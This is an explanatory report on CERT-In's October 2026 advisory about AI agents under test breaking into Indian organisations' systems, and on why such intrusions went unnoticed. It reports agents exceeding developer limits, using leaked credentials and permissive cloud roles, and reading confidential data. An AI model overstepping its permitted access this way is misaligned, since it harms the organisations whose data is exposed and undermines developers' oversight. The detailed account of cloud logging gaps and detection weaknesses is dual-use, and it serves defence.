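# Indian organisations' failure to detect AI agent intrusions, reported by CERT-In in October 2026

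## What did CERT-In report in October 2026?

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that handles cybersecurity incidents, reported that AI agents had entered Indian organisations' live systems (those in real use, with real data) without permission and read confidential records. The agents were being tested at the time. The organisations did not notice the intrusions. The AI companies responsible for the agents discovered the access later, in internal reviews, and told CERT-In. In the same advisory, CERT-In described separate intrusions in which criminals had used freely available AI tools to attack Indian targets for money. *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the news about the agents under test as India's first official account of this kind,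 after similar incidents abroad.

### The agency

CERT-In is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and gets its mandate from section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000. It works to prevent attacks, monitors emerging threats and coordinates the response to incidents. It also sends threat information to organisations in every sector, runs drills and provides forensic support to police investigations. One of its centres looks for attacks by monitoring metadata from Indian cyberspace, which is roughly a record of which machines communicate and when, without the contents of what they send. In 2025, the agency handled more than 2.94 million incidents and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories, according to *CERT-In* (2026), a paper from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (PIB).

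### Agents, credentials, roles and logs

The October advisory, listed under *Advisories* on CERT-In's website, defines an AI agent as software that can plan its own work, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet over long periods. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. An AI model receives a goal and writes a command as text, an ordinary program runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. The loop can run for hours, sometimes without a person checking any of the steps until it ends. The developer sets the goal and the limits, but the agent chooses how to reach the goal. That freedom is most of what makes an agent useful, but it also means nobody can know for certain beforehand which machines the agent will access.

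CERT-In wrote only that the activity took place on the internet during research and evaluation, and did not describe the tasks. Reuters placed the news in a debate about how companies test models with advanced hacking abilities, but CERT-In did not say that the Indian cases began as tests of hacking, and they may not have. Developers have general reasons to test agents on the live internet. Customers want agents that can search websites, download software and work with online services, and a developer cannot measure how well an agent does this on a machine with no connection. A developer can build an imitation of the internet, but imitations are expensive and small, and they tend to lack the clutter of real systems, such as forgotten passwords. Developers also want to know how an agent behaves when nothing in its surroundings shows that it is being tested. However, an agent with a live connection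 can end up in the computer of someone who has no part in the test.

The agent usually needs a credential to get into that computer. A credential proves to a system that its holder may enter. It can be a password, a digital key or a token, which is a string of characters that one program presents to another. Credentials that programs use have to be stored in writing. For example, a web shop that looks up orders in a database needs the database's address, an account name and a password, which its developers commonly put in a configuration file. If outsiders can open that file, the credential is exposed, and anyone who copies it can log in to the database as the shop's program does.

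Keys are also commonly exposed in public code. Many code repositories are open to anyone, so when a programmer publishes code with a key in it, anyone can read the key. Deleting it later does little good, because a repository normally keeps every earlier version of its files and visitors can read those too. The key keeps working until somebody cancels it.

On cloud platforms, which rent computing power and storage to organisations, a program often gets its rights from a cloud service role, a set of permissions that the platform grants to a program or service. These roles can be too permissive. For example, a program that makes small copies of product photographs needs access to only one folder, but an administrator in a hurry may give its role access to everything in storage to avoid the error messages that narrow roles often cause. Anyone who gains control of the program, or of a token that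 the platform has issued to it, can then read the payroll as well.

An audit log records who did what on a system and when, including which account logged in, from which address, and which files it opened. The organisation that owns the system keeps this log. An agent's developer can keep its own comparable record of every command the agent issued and every reply it received. A single intrusion may therefore leave traces in two places, held by two parties that don't know of each other.

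### The October advisory

CERT-In issued its advisory late on a Thursday night, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). CERT-In numbered it CIAD-2026-0049, titled it "AI Agents as Attack Vectors" and rated its severity as critical. The subtitle mentions both the agents under evaluation and the misuse of open-source tools, so the rating applies to the two together and not to the AI companies' tests alone.

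The incidents came to light through voluntary disclosures by AI model providers (the companies that develop AI models) and through CERT-In's own threat hunting and forensic analysis of suspicious activity. Threat hunting means actively searching for intruders that have not triggered an alarm. CERT-In attributed its knowledge of the agents under test to the providers' disclosures, and its knowledge of the criminal attacks to threat hunting. It attributed no separate group of incidents to forensic analysis, which seems to have informed its remarks on how fast the intrusions went and what made them possible.

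The advisory presents its findings in four numbered items. The first covers the agents under test and the second covers the criminals, each under a heading that describes how CERT-In learned of them. The last two items are under a separate heading, as observations from CERT-In's own analysis. They mix findings about both groups, so a hurried reader can easily attribute a finding about one group to the other.

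### The disclosed cases

CERT-In wrote that it had recently received multiple disclosures from AI model providers. The plural "providers" suggests at least two companies. According to these disclosures, models under research and evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, some containing personal data or confidential material. The agents got in through permissive cloud service roles and by using credentials and connection settings they found in application configuration and public code repositories. CERT-In did not name anyone, give dates, or say how many organisations or records were involved. Kanchwala, in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*, added that the agency had not linked the Indian cases to any named company or to a breach abroad that OpenAI had disclosed in July.

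CERT-In did not publish the steps of any single case either, but the elements it listed suggest how a simple one might run. An agent that needs data for a task searches public code and finds a configuration file containing a database's address and a working password. The database accepts the password, as it would from anyone, and the agent retrieves records. No step requires the agent to defeat a defence, and an agent that chooses each command by whether it advances its goal may treat a working password like any other useful find. This is a reconstruction, and the real cases may have been more complicated.

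CERT-In wrote that the models' actions in the disclosed cases went beyond what the AI companies had permitted, meaning the task they set and the limits on how an agent could complete it. It also said that the organisations that owned the systems had not authorised the access. An AI company cannot authorise its agent to enter another organisation's database, so entering an Indian company's records would have been unauthorised even if the agents had kept strictly to badly drawn instructions. Because the agents also exceeded their instructions, the fault does not lie solely in careless instructions.

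The advisory describes agents reading data in the disclosed cases. It does not mention agents altering or deleting records, demanding money or damaging systems. Whether the reading counts as data theft depends partly on how theft is defined. An agent that runs on its developer's computers receives a copy of whatever it reads, and that copy may well remain in the record of the run, so personal data probably left the organisations' systems. But CERT-In did not report that anyone had sought the data for its own sake or used it afterwards.

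CERT-In found that, in the disclosed cases, agents re-derived and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. Re-deriving a credential means working it out or finding it again. An agent normally starts a new run with no memory of the last one, so a second agent with a similar task can find the same password in the same way, without any plan to return. There may therefore be more intrusions than leaked passwords. The reuse also means that nothing on the AI company's side prevented it, and that the credential stayed exposed and valid between operations unless they ran at the same time. CERT-In did not say how far apart the operations were, or whether the same company ran them.

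### The criminal campaign

Through threat hunting, CERT-In found attacks that people had launched with malicious intent. It described a financially motivated campaign against Indian entities, in which the attackers misused what it called "AI-native offensive-security frameworks". These are software kits for attacking a system to find its weak points, normally at the owner's request. AI agents carry out much of the searching and breaking in that a human specialist would otherwise do by hand. The kits are open source, so anyone can download and change them. The attackers used them for reconnaissance, which is the search for promising targets and openings, and then to exploit what they found.

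CERT-In observed that people were still misusing these kits and giving them new names, and that many copies were running on infrastructure in several countries. It took this as a sign that "ready-made" tools for intrusion by AI agents are now widely available. A would-be intruder no longer has to build the tool, or perhaps even understand it very well. However, the number of copies does not show how many were used against India, and some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

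In this campaign, the agentic tools cut the time between first entry and final impact from days to a few hours. The final impact is the damage or gain the attacker was after. In attacks for money, this is often stealing data or locking files for ransom, though CERT-In did not specify which it had seen. The attackers also ran several agents in parallel, for periods of hours to days. The two figures probably measure different things. The shorter one starts when an attacker gets in, while the longer one may include the search beforehand and work against several targets at once.

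Victims that had only partly repaired their systems were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. An organisation might, for instance, change the password the attacker had used but overlook a second key in the same file. A partial repair sometimes keeps a busy human intruder out for a few weeks, but agents can easily repeat a search.

None of these findings comes from the disclosed cases. CERT-In did not report that an agent under test had caused damage within a few hours of getting in, or that it had returned to exploit a poor repair. The only apparent parallel is the repeated use of an exposed credential, and it differs in kind because in the campaign a person wanted to get back in.

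Some press accounts blurred the two categories. Pereira (2026), in *Black October Gets Worse*, an article on the Indian technology site Sify, wrote first that agentic programs were attacking live systems in India, then that criminals were using "these" programs for financial gain, and then that the providers of the models had reported the incidents voluntarily. A reader could reasonably conclude that AI companies had admitted responsibility for a wave of crime, or that criminals had obtained the agents under test, but CERT-In reported neither. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, was more careful. Its report, published by The New Indian Express as *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), distinguished the two categories at the outset and attributed the shortened attacks and the repeat attacks only to the criminal campaign.

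### The weaknesses

CERT-In wrote that the root weaknesses were conventional in all the recent incidents involving AI agents. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) reported that both kinds of attacker had used old, well-known security gaps.

The gaps that the Press Trust of India reported included credentials and keys that organisations had left exposed in source code, the histories of public repositories and configuration files. CERT-In also described disclosed cases in which cloud service roles had more permissions than their programs needed. These are all lapses in routine security, so an outsider could exploit them without discovering an unknown software flaw. A patient person with a search engine could have found many of them.

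AI agents can persist longer than people at tedious tasks, such as searching old versions of public code for forgotten keys, most of which no longer work. An agent can test each key and move on. Kanchwala reported CERT-In as saying that the agents found and exploited the gaps faster and at greater scale than human attackers do. The evidence for speed is stronger for the criminal campaign, where CERT-In gave a before-and-after comparison, than for the disclosed cases, where it gave none. Agents' persistence matters in both, because many organisations have in effect relied on nobody bothering to look, and that protection weakens as searching takes less effort.

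CERT-In had made a similar point five months earlier, in a blueprint of 25 May on defence against AI-assisted attacks. It argued that as attackers need less time to exploit a weakness, how long the weakness stays open becomes a critical risk in its own right (CERT-In, 2026). Its examples of such weaknesses included weak credentials, exposed services and misconfigured systems.

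## What does CERT-In's statement about detection establish?

CERT-In's claim that nobody noticed the agents rests on two statements in its October advisory. After summarising all the incidents, CERT-In wrote that the affected organisations "could not detect the unauthorized access on their own". In the item on the disclosed cases, it wrote that "None of the affected organizations detected the access" and that the AI companies had disclosed every incident after an internal review. The second statement is safer to rely on because it plainly describes a defined group of cases. The first may mean a good deal more, depending on which organisations CERT-In had in mind and how literally it meant "could not".

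### Which organisations?

The "could not" sentence comes right after CERT-In's list of how both kinds of incident came to light, so "the affected organizations" probably means all of them, including the victims of the criminal campaign. If so, Indian organisations missed hostile intruders who were after money as well as agents that strayed during a test, which is a more serious finding.

CERT-In's wording, however, supports a narrower reading. In the advisory's title and opening summary, it used "unauthorized access" only for the agents under evaluation. It described the criminals' activity as misuse, reconnaissance, exploitation and intrusions. "The unauthorized access" may therefore refer only to the agents. The Reuters report in The Straits Times likewise applied the failure to detect only to the disclosed cases.

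The campaign's victims are also some evidence against the broad reading. Some of them had repaired part of their systems before the attackers returned, so they knew about the intrusion by then. They may have learned of it from CERT-In, which would be consistent with "on their own", but they may also have noticed the damage themselves, for example by finding locked files and a ransom demand. The broad reading could still be correct if "detect" means noticing an intruder before the damage is done, but CERT-In did not define the word. The narrow reading seems more likely, though the text is not conclusive.

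CERT-In also seems to have missed the agents under test. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, found it encouraging that domestic capacity had caught the criminal campaign, but noted that the evaluation incidents became known only through the AI companies. CERT-In's failure to detect these incidents is not very surprising, because the metadata it monitors can show that two machines connected but can't easily show whether the visitor had permission.

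### "Could not" and "did not"

Strictly, an organisation that "could not" detect an intruder lacked the means to do so. In everyday English, though, "could not" often describes a failed attempt. Someone who says "I couldn't find my keys" doesn't mean that the keys were impossible to find. CERT-In may likewise have meant only that the organisations did not detect the intruders, which leaves open whether they had the means and failed to use them.

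An intrusion can go unnoticed for different reasons. Suppose an agent uses working passwords to enter the customer databases of three companies. The first company never switched on logging of database reads, so it has no record of the intrusion. The second has a complete audit log, which shows the web shop's account connecting from an unfamiliar address and copying 40,000 customer records, but nobody opens the log unless something breaks. At the third, monitoring software raises an alert at two in the morning, but the analyst on duty assumes a developer is working late and closes the alert.

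CERT-In could truthfully say that a company had not detected the access if it kept no logs, kept a log that nobody read, or dismissed an alert. Only the company without logs could not have detected the access with the systems it had. The company with the unread log needs a person or program to check it. The company that dismissed the alert needs better rules for checking alerts, and would gain little from more monitoring software. CERT-In did not say which of these happened, and the answer may well differ between the affected organisations.

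Rajesh Chhabra, who manages the security firm Acronis's business in India and Asia, came close to the stronger claim. He told Business Standard that a leaked credential or an unnecessary permission gives easy access without setting off any alarm, which makes the intrusion invisible to security measures. But he was describing this kind of access in general and did not claim to have examined the affected systems. An intrusion that sets off no alarm can also still leave evidence, as the unread log shows.

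CERT-In did not explain how it knew that nobody had noticed the intrusions. It could have asked the organisations, examined their logs, or inferred the answer from their silence. The AI companies could not have told it much, because a developer's record of a run would show if a password suddenly stopped working, but not whether an analyst received an alert. The reuse of an exposed credential offers some indirect support. Unless the operations overlapped, it suggests that at least one organisation had not acted, though it might still have noticed something.

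### What CERT-In left out

The advisory has few of the details that would help to answer these questions. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) listed many of the gaps. CERT-In did not name the AI companies, models, organisations or sectors involved, and gave no numbers. It did not say whether anyone had copied or kept the data, or whether the organisations had been told. Deshmukh's *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚* (2026), a Japanese-language blog post based on a report in The Hindu, noted that the agency had also withheld the dates and origins of the intrusions. CERT-In also did not say how much time passed between an intrusion and its disclosure, or whether it had checked any organisation's logs. It appears to have published no clarification by early December 2026.

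How harshly to judge the organisations depends heavily on how long they had to detect the access before an AI company reported it. If the company reviewed its records the next morning and reported the access at once, an organisation had less than a day to spot one odd login, and many competent security teams would have missed it. Failing to find the login in the logs over six months is harder to excuse. CERT-In's statement that none of the organisations detected the access would be true in either case.

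The strength of the evidence depends partly on whether CERT-In or the AI companies told the organisations about the intrusions. An organisation that knows about an intrusion can check its logs and report what its staff noticed at the time. If nobody told the organisations, CERT-In cannot have asked them what they had noticed, and "none" would rest largely on their not having reported anything. Deshmukh raised the possibility that the AI companies had privately informed a single government agency, as first happened after a similar intrusion in Australia. The affected organisations might then have no way to find out. According to the same post, the leading AI companies' official statements did not mention unauthorised access to Indian systems.

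Organisations that read the advisory could not easily check their own systems for these intruders, because CERT-In published no indicators of compromise, as The Hacker News pointed out. These are technical traces of an intruder, such as the internet addresses it connected from, that other organisations can search for in their logs. Without them, an organisation can still look for unusual logins in general.

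### What "none" can show

CERT-In said that none of the targeted organisations had detected the agent, but it did not say how many were targeted. Business Standard wrote that "most" of the targeted companies had been unaware, which would mean that some had noticed, but CERT-In's word was "none". Not knowing the total limits what anyone can infer about how often organisations would notice such an agent, as a short calculation shows.

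Suppose that every organisation has the same probability, *p*, of detecting an agent that gets in this way, and that their results are independent. Each organisation misses the agent with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A higher detection rate makes this less likely. By a common convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they would not reject, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

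| Affected organisations (*n*) | Detections | 95% upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 78% |
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |

With three organisations, the upper bound on the detection rate is 63%. At that rate, all three would still miss the agent about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Zero detections out of three is therefore compatible with fairly good monitoring, as well as with none at all. Zero out of thirty would be much harder to reconcile with good monitoring. CERT-In's statement refers to "organisations", so we know only that there were at least two.

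The bound is a limit on the detection rate, not an estimate of it. One way to get a single estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating all detection rates as equally likely. After *n* misses and no detections, it gives a rate of 1/(*n* + 2), which is 20% for three organisations and about 3% for thirty.

Both figures depend on the cases being independent, which they may not be. Several organisations might use the same software contractor, who set up their databases and monitoring in the same way. Ten clients of one careless contractor would provide little more evidence than one client would. Repeated intrusions into a single organisation would add little for the same reason. When cases are related like this, the true upper bound is higher than the formula gives.

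The cases would also have to be representative of the group the figure is meant to describe. Here the agents got in through lapses in routine security, and an organisation that is careless with its keys is probably careless with its logs too. If so, such organisations detect a smaller share of intrusions than Indian organisations in general, and even thirty cases would not show how likely a well-run bank, for instance, would be to detect one.

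### How the cases reached CERT-In

The calculation also assumes that an organisation's chance of appearing among the disclosed cases did not depend on how well it defended itself or whether it noticed the agent, though both probably affected that chance strongly.

An agent that fails to get in leaves no breach to disclose. If an organisation finds and cancels a leaked password in time, an agent that tries it gets an error message and moves on. *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026) described suspected agent activity against Canadian government websites in September. Canada's Cyber Security Centre saw no sign that anyone had compromised government systems. If similar attempts failed in India, an AI company looking for breaches in its records would have had little reason to report them. The disclosed cases show that some Indian organisations did not stop an agent, but they cannot show how often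 organisations did.

CERT-In's count may also exclude organisations that caught an agent themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and contained an agent that had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible after Hugging Face's own report, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models*. If an Indian organisation had done the same, its case would have come to light through the victim, and CERT-In would presumably not have listed it among incidents that AI companies discovered in internal reviews. Because CERT-In grouped these cases by how it had learned of them, it is close to true by definition that the AI companies disclosed "every case".

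One victim's discovery can prompt a review that finds intrusions other victims missed. Deshmukh wrote that OpenAI published its account of the Australian intrusion only after the Hugging Face incident had forced it to investigate. A review that starts with one complaint will mostly find intrusions that nobody else has complained about. There is no evidence that the Indian disclosures began this way, but if they did, a count of zero detections would be less surprising.

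Still, selection does not fully explain "none". An organisation might notice a strange login but be unable to trace it to an AI company because the connection came from a rented cloud server. It would probably blame a human hacker and cancel the password. If the AI company later found the same intrusion in its records, the case would reach CERT-In as a disclosure even though the organisation had detected it. CERT-In counted no such cases. If it asked the organisations, that is evidence that they failed to detect the intrusions, but if it did not ask, it could easily have missed one. Even an organisation that reported the login to CERT-In would have filed it as an ordinary hacking incident, and someone would have had to pick it out from the millions the agency handles each year and match it to the AI company's disclosure.

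CERT-In's account leaves out any intrusion that the Indian organisation did not notice and that the agent's company either did not look for or found and kept quiet about. A proper review can be a large job. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in every 47,000, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. CERT-In has not linked those incidents to India. A small developer that deletes its records after each test could not do such a review. Ravindran and Joshi warned that if only the companies that build and run the agents have the means to record such incidents, countries will depend on those companies' good faith to detect and disclose them.

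## Why can an agent using a valid credential go unnoticed?

A valid credential works for whoever holds it, so a system that accepts one can't distinguish an AI agent from the rightful program by the credential alone. The agent may still behave oddly, but the organisation will notice only if a log records the behaviour and a person or program checks the log. The large cloud platforms mostly don't record reads of individual files unless the customer turns that logging on. Organisations that do record them must find a few hostile requests among a huge number of ordinary ones.

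### How intrusion detection works

The survey *Autonomous Threat Detection and Response in Cloud Security* (2026) describes detection software that compares activity with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. A signature might be a piece of a known malicious program, a request that exploits a known software flaw, or a long run of wrong passwords. Other rules watch for a single telling event. For example, Elastic's *AWS IAM CompromisedKeyQuarantine Policy Attached to User* documents a rule that runs every five minutes and raises an alert if Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, has restricted an account after finding that its credentials had leaked.

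An agent with a working key gives signature rules little to match. It uses no malware and exploits no flaw, and if the key works the first time, there is no series of failed logins. Its request for a record can look exactly like one from the program that normally uses the key.

Another kind of software learns how each account normally behaves and flags departures. GuardDuty and Azure Defender, the monitoring tools of AWS and Microsoft, score activity against past patterns, according to *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025). *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) examined whether software would find 26 types of anomaly planted in a test environment, including an unknown device, one account appearing in two distant cities within minutes, and someone using tools for the live service at night.

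This second kind of software has the best chance of catching the agent, because the agent probably connects from an address that the account has never used. But if the account belongs to a program on rented servers, its address may change every week anyway. The evidence may also be scattered. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* treats an attack as a set of events spread over the logs of several systems. A strange address in one log and an unusual request in another may each seem too minor to report, even if together they would look suspicious.

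Finally, people examine the alerts and sometimes search the logs when there has been no alert. They can use knowledge that the software lacks, such as that a program for resizing photographs has no reason to open the payroll. But an analyst reading one log entry per second would need 23 days without a break to read two million entries, and an intruder may need only minutes. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes a real case in which attackers with exposed keys gained full control of a company's cloud account in under ten minutes.

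### An invented example

Suppose a furniture retailer keeps its invoices in cloud storage. Every night a program uses an access key that opens everything in storage to read about 5,000 of them and prepare the accounts. A programmer publishes the program's code and forgets that the key is in it. Months later, an AI agent under test needs sample invoices for a task and finds the code.

The retailer's logs contain nothing about this first step, because the agent reads the code on the code host's computers. Only an outsider could warn the retailer that the key is public, though such a warning can come quickly. When an engineer at the consultancy Xebia deliberately published an AWS key on the code-hosting site GitHub, AWS restricted the key 67 seconds later and sent a warning email within two minutes, according to Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*.

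The engineer was waiting for that email, but the retailer's copy might go to someone who left the company years ago. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) examined 7,590 leaked user keys that still worked and found that AWS had already restricted 929 of them (12%), but their owners had not cancelled them. Other owners get no warning. AWS restricts a key only when it detects the leak, typically by scanning GitHub, so a key that leaks elsewhere can work until its owner acts, according to Security Arsenal's *9,300 Leaked AWS Access Keys Still Active* (2026). A password the retailer chose for its own database is even harder for outsiders to spot, because it has no standard format and no issuer is looking for it.

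AWS designed the restriction to limit fraud that runs up charges on the key owner's account. The current version, last edited in March 2026, also blocks requests to list or read files in S3, AWS's main storage service. It would therefore stop the intrusion in this example if the retailer used S3 and AWS had found the key. However, the blocked actions do not include reads from DynamoDB, one of AWS's database services.

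If nobody has spotted the leaked key, an agent can use it without going through a login page. The platform checks the key with each request and requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, only if the customer has set that up. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, may record the first request by default, with the account, the time and the address it came from. An alert about an unfamiliar address could draw attention to this entry, which is otherwise easy to miss. Security Arsenal, which sells monitoring services, wrote that most organisations ignore the usual first sign of someone trying out a leaked key.

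If the agent had found a database password instead of a cloud key, the evidence would depend on the database's settings. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, does not record successful connections or queries by default.

The agent then lists what is in storage and reads 300 invoices. The table shows which requests the three largest cloud platforms log by default in their general storage services. A "container" is a top-level folder.

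| Request | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change who has access | Logged | Logged | Logged |
| List the containers | Logged | Not logged | Not logged |
| List the files in a container | Not logged | Not logged | Not logged |
| Read a file | Not logged | Not logged | Not logged |

By default, AWS's CloudTrail doesn't log reads and writes of individual files, which AWS calls "data events". Customers can turn this logging on but pay extra for it, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. CloudTrail does log requests that concern a whole container by default, and customers can view the last 90 days of them, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that Google always logs administrative changes but leaves logs of data access off, except in its data-analysis service BigQuery, because they can grow very large.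 Azure doesn't store logs of requests to files until the customer creates a setting for them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. Trend Micro's *Storage blob logging* also lists the logging of reads, writes and deletions on Azure as disabled by default.

These defaults are understandable, because a busy web shop may read files thousands of times a minute and most customers would never look at the entries. All three platforms would have logged the agent creating a new user account, but it only read invoices. A retailer with default settings therefore could not find out afterwards which ones it had read, even if an AI company reported the access and gave the exact time. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for any storage that holds sensitive data.

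*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes using decoys to catch intruders who have working credentials, but it assumes that CloudTrail captures data events. An organisation using CloudTrail's default settings would have to turn on this logging before it could use the method as described.

Turning on the log may not be enough either. The monitoring firm Expel's *Google Cloud Platform* guide shows customers how to enable logs of data access, but Expel does not run detection on them. It uses them to investigate alerts from other sources. If the retailer had such a service, its log would contain all 300 reads, but they would not trigger an alert.

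Software that did watch the reads might not flag them, because 300 invoices is few for an account that reads 5,000 a night. A good rule could still flag them for coming from an unfamiliar address, or at noon instead of at night. Alarms triggered by damage would not go off, since the agent has changed nothing. A spending alarm would not go off either, because reading 300 small files costs almost nothing. Truffle Security could read the budget settings behind 2,754 leaked keys and found a spending alert in only 9.5% of the accounts.

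### The base-rate problem

A company that logged everything and made its detector very sensitive would catch more hostile requests, but nearly all of its alarms could be false.

Suppose that a company receives 2,000,000 authenticated requests a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day:

- True alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18
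- False alarms: 1,999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 18 / (18 + 2,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, because the detector wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand and there are about 100,000 legitimate requests for every hostile one. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms take 168 hours to check, or a full working day for 21 analysts.

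Even if the detector caught every hostile request, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. The company would gain more by reducing false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine in every million legitimate requests, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

The calculation overstates the work in one respect, because security teams don't usually check every alarm separately. Suppose the 2,000 false alarms come from 150 accounts and the 18 true ones all come from one other account. If the team groups alarms by account, it has 151 cases to check, which would take one analyst about a day and a half at the same pace. The share of real cases is still below 1%, but the team could plausibly find the intruder. The team can also silence alarms from accounts it considers harmless, although this is dangerous if an intruder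 has the key to one of them.

In another respect, the calculation is generous, because few companies receive 20 hostile requests a day. If an agent gets in once a year, every alarm on the other 364 days is false, and analysts will learn to expect false alarms. The 90% is also generous, since it would be hard to reach against an intruder who behaves much like the account's owner.

The same arithmetic appears in real data on a related problem, finding leaked keys on websites. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for text that looked like a key to one of 14 services. Of about 2 million candidates, only 1,748, or 0.09%, were working keys. Most of the rest came from one broad pattern that also matched harmless identifiers, and some were real keys that their owners had cancelled. Narrower patterns were far more accurate. Keys for the messaging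 service Telegram have a distinctive format, and 85% of those candidates worked. A request made with a stolen key has no such format, so a detector has to rely on weaker signs, such as the address it came from.

Companies also rarely know how many intruders their detectors miss. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan and Brautbar, 2026) warned that fixed rules and anomaly detection could produce many false alarms. In a case study on CloudTrail logs, it tested a method that adapts as the organisation changes, but it evaluated only the events the method had flagged, so it could not estimate how many attacks the method had missed. Most companies probably have the same problem, because their analysts check alarms but not the requests that raised none.

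### Why machine accounts are hard to watch

The account in the invented example belongs to a program, and such machine accounts lack some of the protections that make an employee's stolen password less useful. An employee who logs in from a new place may have to confirm the login on a phone. A program that runs overnight cannot do this, so requiring a code would stop the company's own nightly work. Security Arsenal wrote that almost nobody enforces a second factor for access by programs, although AWS allows it.

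Many warning signs also depend on the user being human. If someone who works in Mumbai during the day logs in from São Paulo that night, the login is suspicious, but a program may well run at night or on servers in several countries at once. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* therefore classifies anomalies in machine accounts separately from those in people's accounts.

An agent using a machine account's valid credential is hard to spot unless somebody knows what the program should do. In principle, machine accounts should be easier to watch than people, because programs are more regular. If an invoice program always runs at two in the morning from one server, a simple rule would catch a request made at noon from anywhere else. But often several programs share a key, or a developer borrows it to test something from a laptop, and the account no longer has a clear pattern.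 The person who created the account may also have left.

Machine keys can also last for years. Demirkapi's *Secrets and Shadows* reports that AWS recommended pairs of secret keys for programs' access until late 2022. AWS now warns against long-lived keys, but programs that run outside AWS still need them to obtain short-lived ones. A program's key can stay in a forgotten file until someone looks for it, whereas an employee often notices when a password stops working and may report that it leaked.

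Organisations may leave a leaked key active because cancelling it could break whatever depends on it. According to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article that promotes the products of the security firm GitGuardian, a security engineer can often see that a leaked key works, but not which services would fail without it. The developers who would know are busy with other work, so the engineer's request ends up in their backlog. This seems a plausible explanation of how careful people can leave a dangerous key active for years.

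### How many keys leak, and how long they last

The best-known figures on leaked keys come from companies that sell tools for finding them. These companies have the data, but they also gain if the problem looks large.

GitGuardian scans new public code on GitHub for secrets, its term for passwords, keys and other credentials. It uses known formats where they exist and machine learning for the rest. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. That growth rate uses a revised 2024 count of about 21 million, down from the original 23.8 million reported in Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. GitGuardian had improved its method for removing false matches and rescanned code back to 2021, so the revised figure is the right one for comparison.

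Public contributions to GitHub grew by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets, so the number of secrets per contribution fell slightly. Programmers therefore did not necessarily become more careless. But for an agent that searches public code, the total number of secrets matters more than the rate.

GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. These percentages exclude secrets that no longer worked when the company first tested them, so they don't apply to all secrets leaked in 2022. GitGuardian also estimated that about 10% of working secrets can do little harm, for example because they only open a test system.

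Truffle Security, which also sells tools for finding leaked keys, timed its study to coincide with a product launch. It had collected 64,024 unique AWS keys from public code, datasets and other places, all of which worked when first found. In August 2026 it retested the 10,616 for which it had complete credentials, and 88% still worked. This is higher than GitGuardian's 64%, but Truffle tested only AWS keys, some of them found recently, while GitGuardian tested many kinds of credential, all discovered at least three years earlier.

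The median age of the 2,903 working keys whose creation date Truffle could read was five years, though a key may have leaked long after it was created. Most of the keys seem unimportant. Median spending in July was three cents in the accounts where Truffle could see it, and Truffle concluded that the typical leaked key opens an abandoned experiment. But a small share of the keys are dangerous. Truffle could link 817 of the 9,308 working keys to a business, and 768 of those gave full control of the company's account.

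Demir and colleagues, university researchers with no product to sell, found 1,748 working keys on 9,804 websites, including those of banks and public-safety systems. The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average. The count is a minimum, because the researchers tested keys for only 14 services. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites the security firm Intruder, which found about 42,000 exposed tokens of 334 kinds in about 5 million web applications in December 2025.

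About half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks after Demir and colleagues told the owners. Many owners had apparently not known about the leak, or had not thought it urgent until then. These studies show that an agent searching public code and websites is likely to find working keys, and that those keys will often still work a year later. None of the studies measured Indian organisations separately or tested the credentials in the disclosed cases.

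### What AI agents may add

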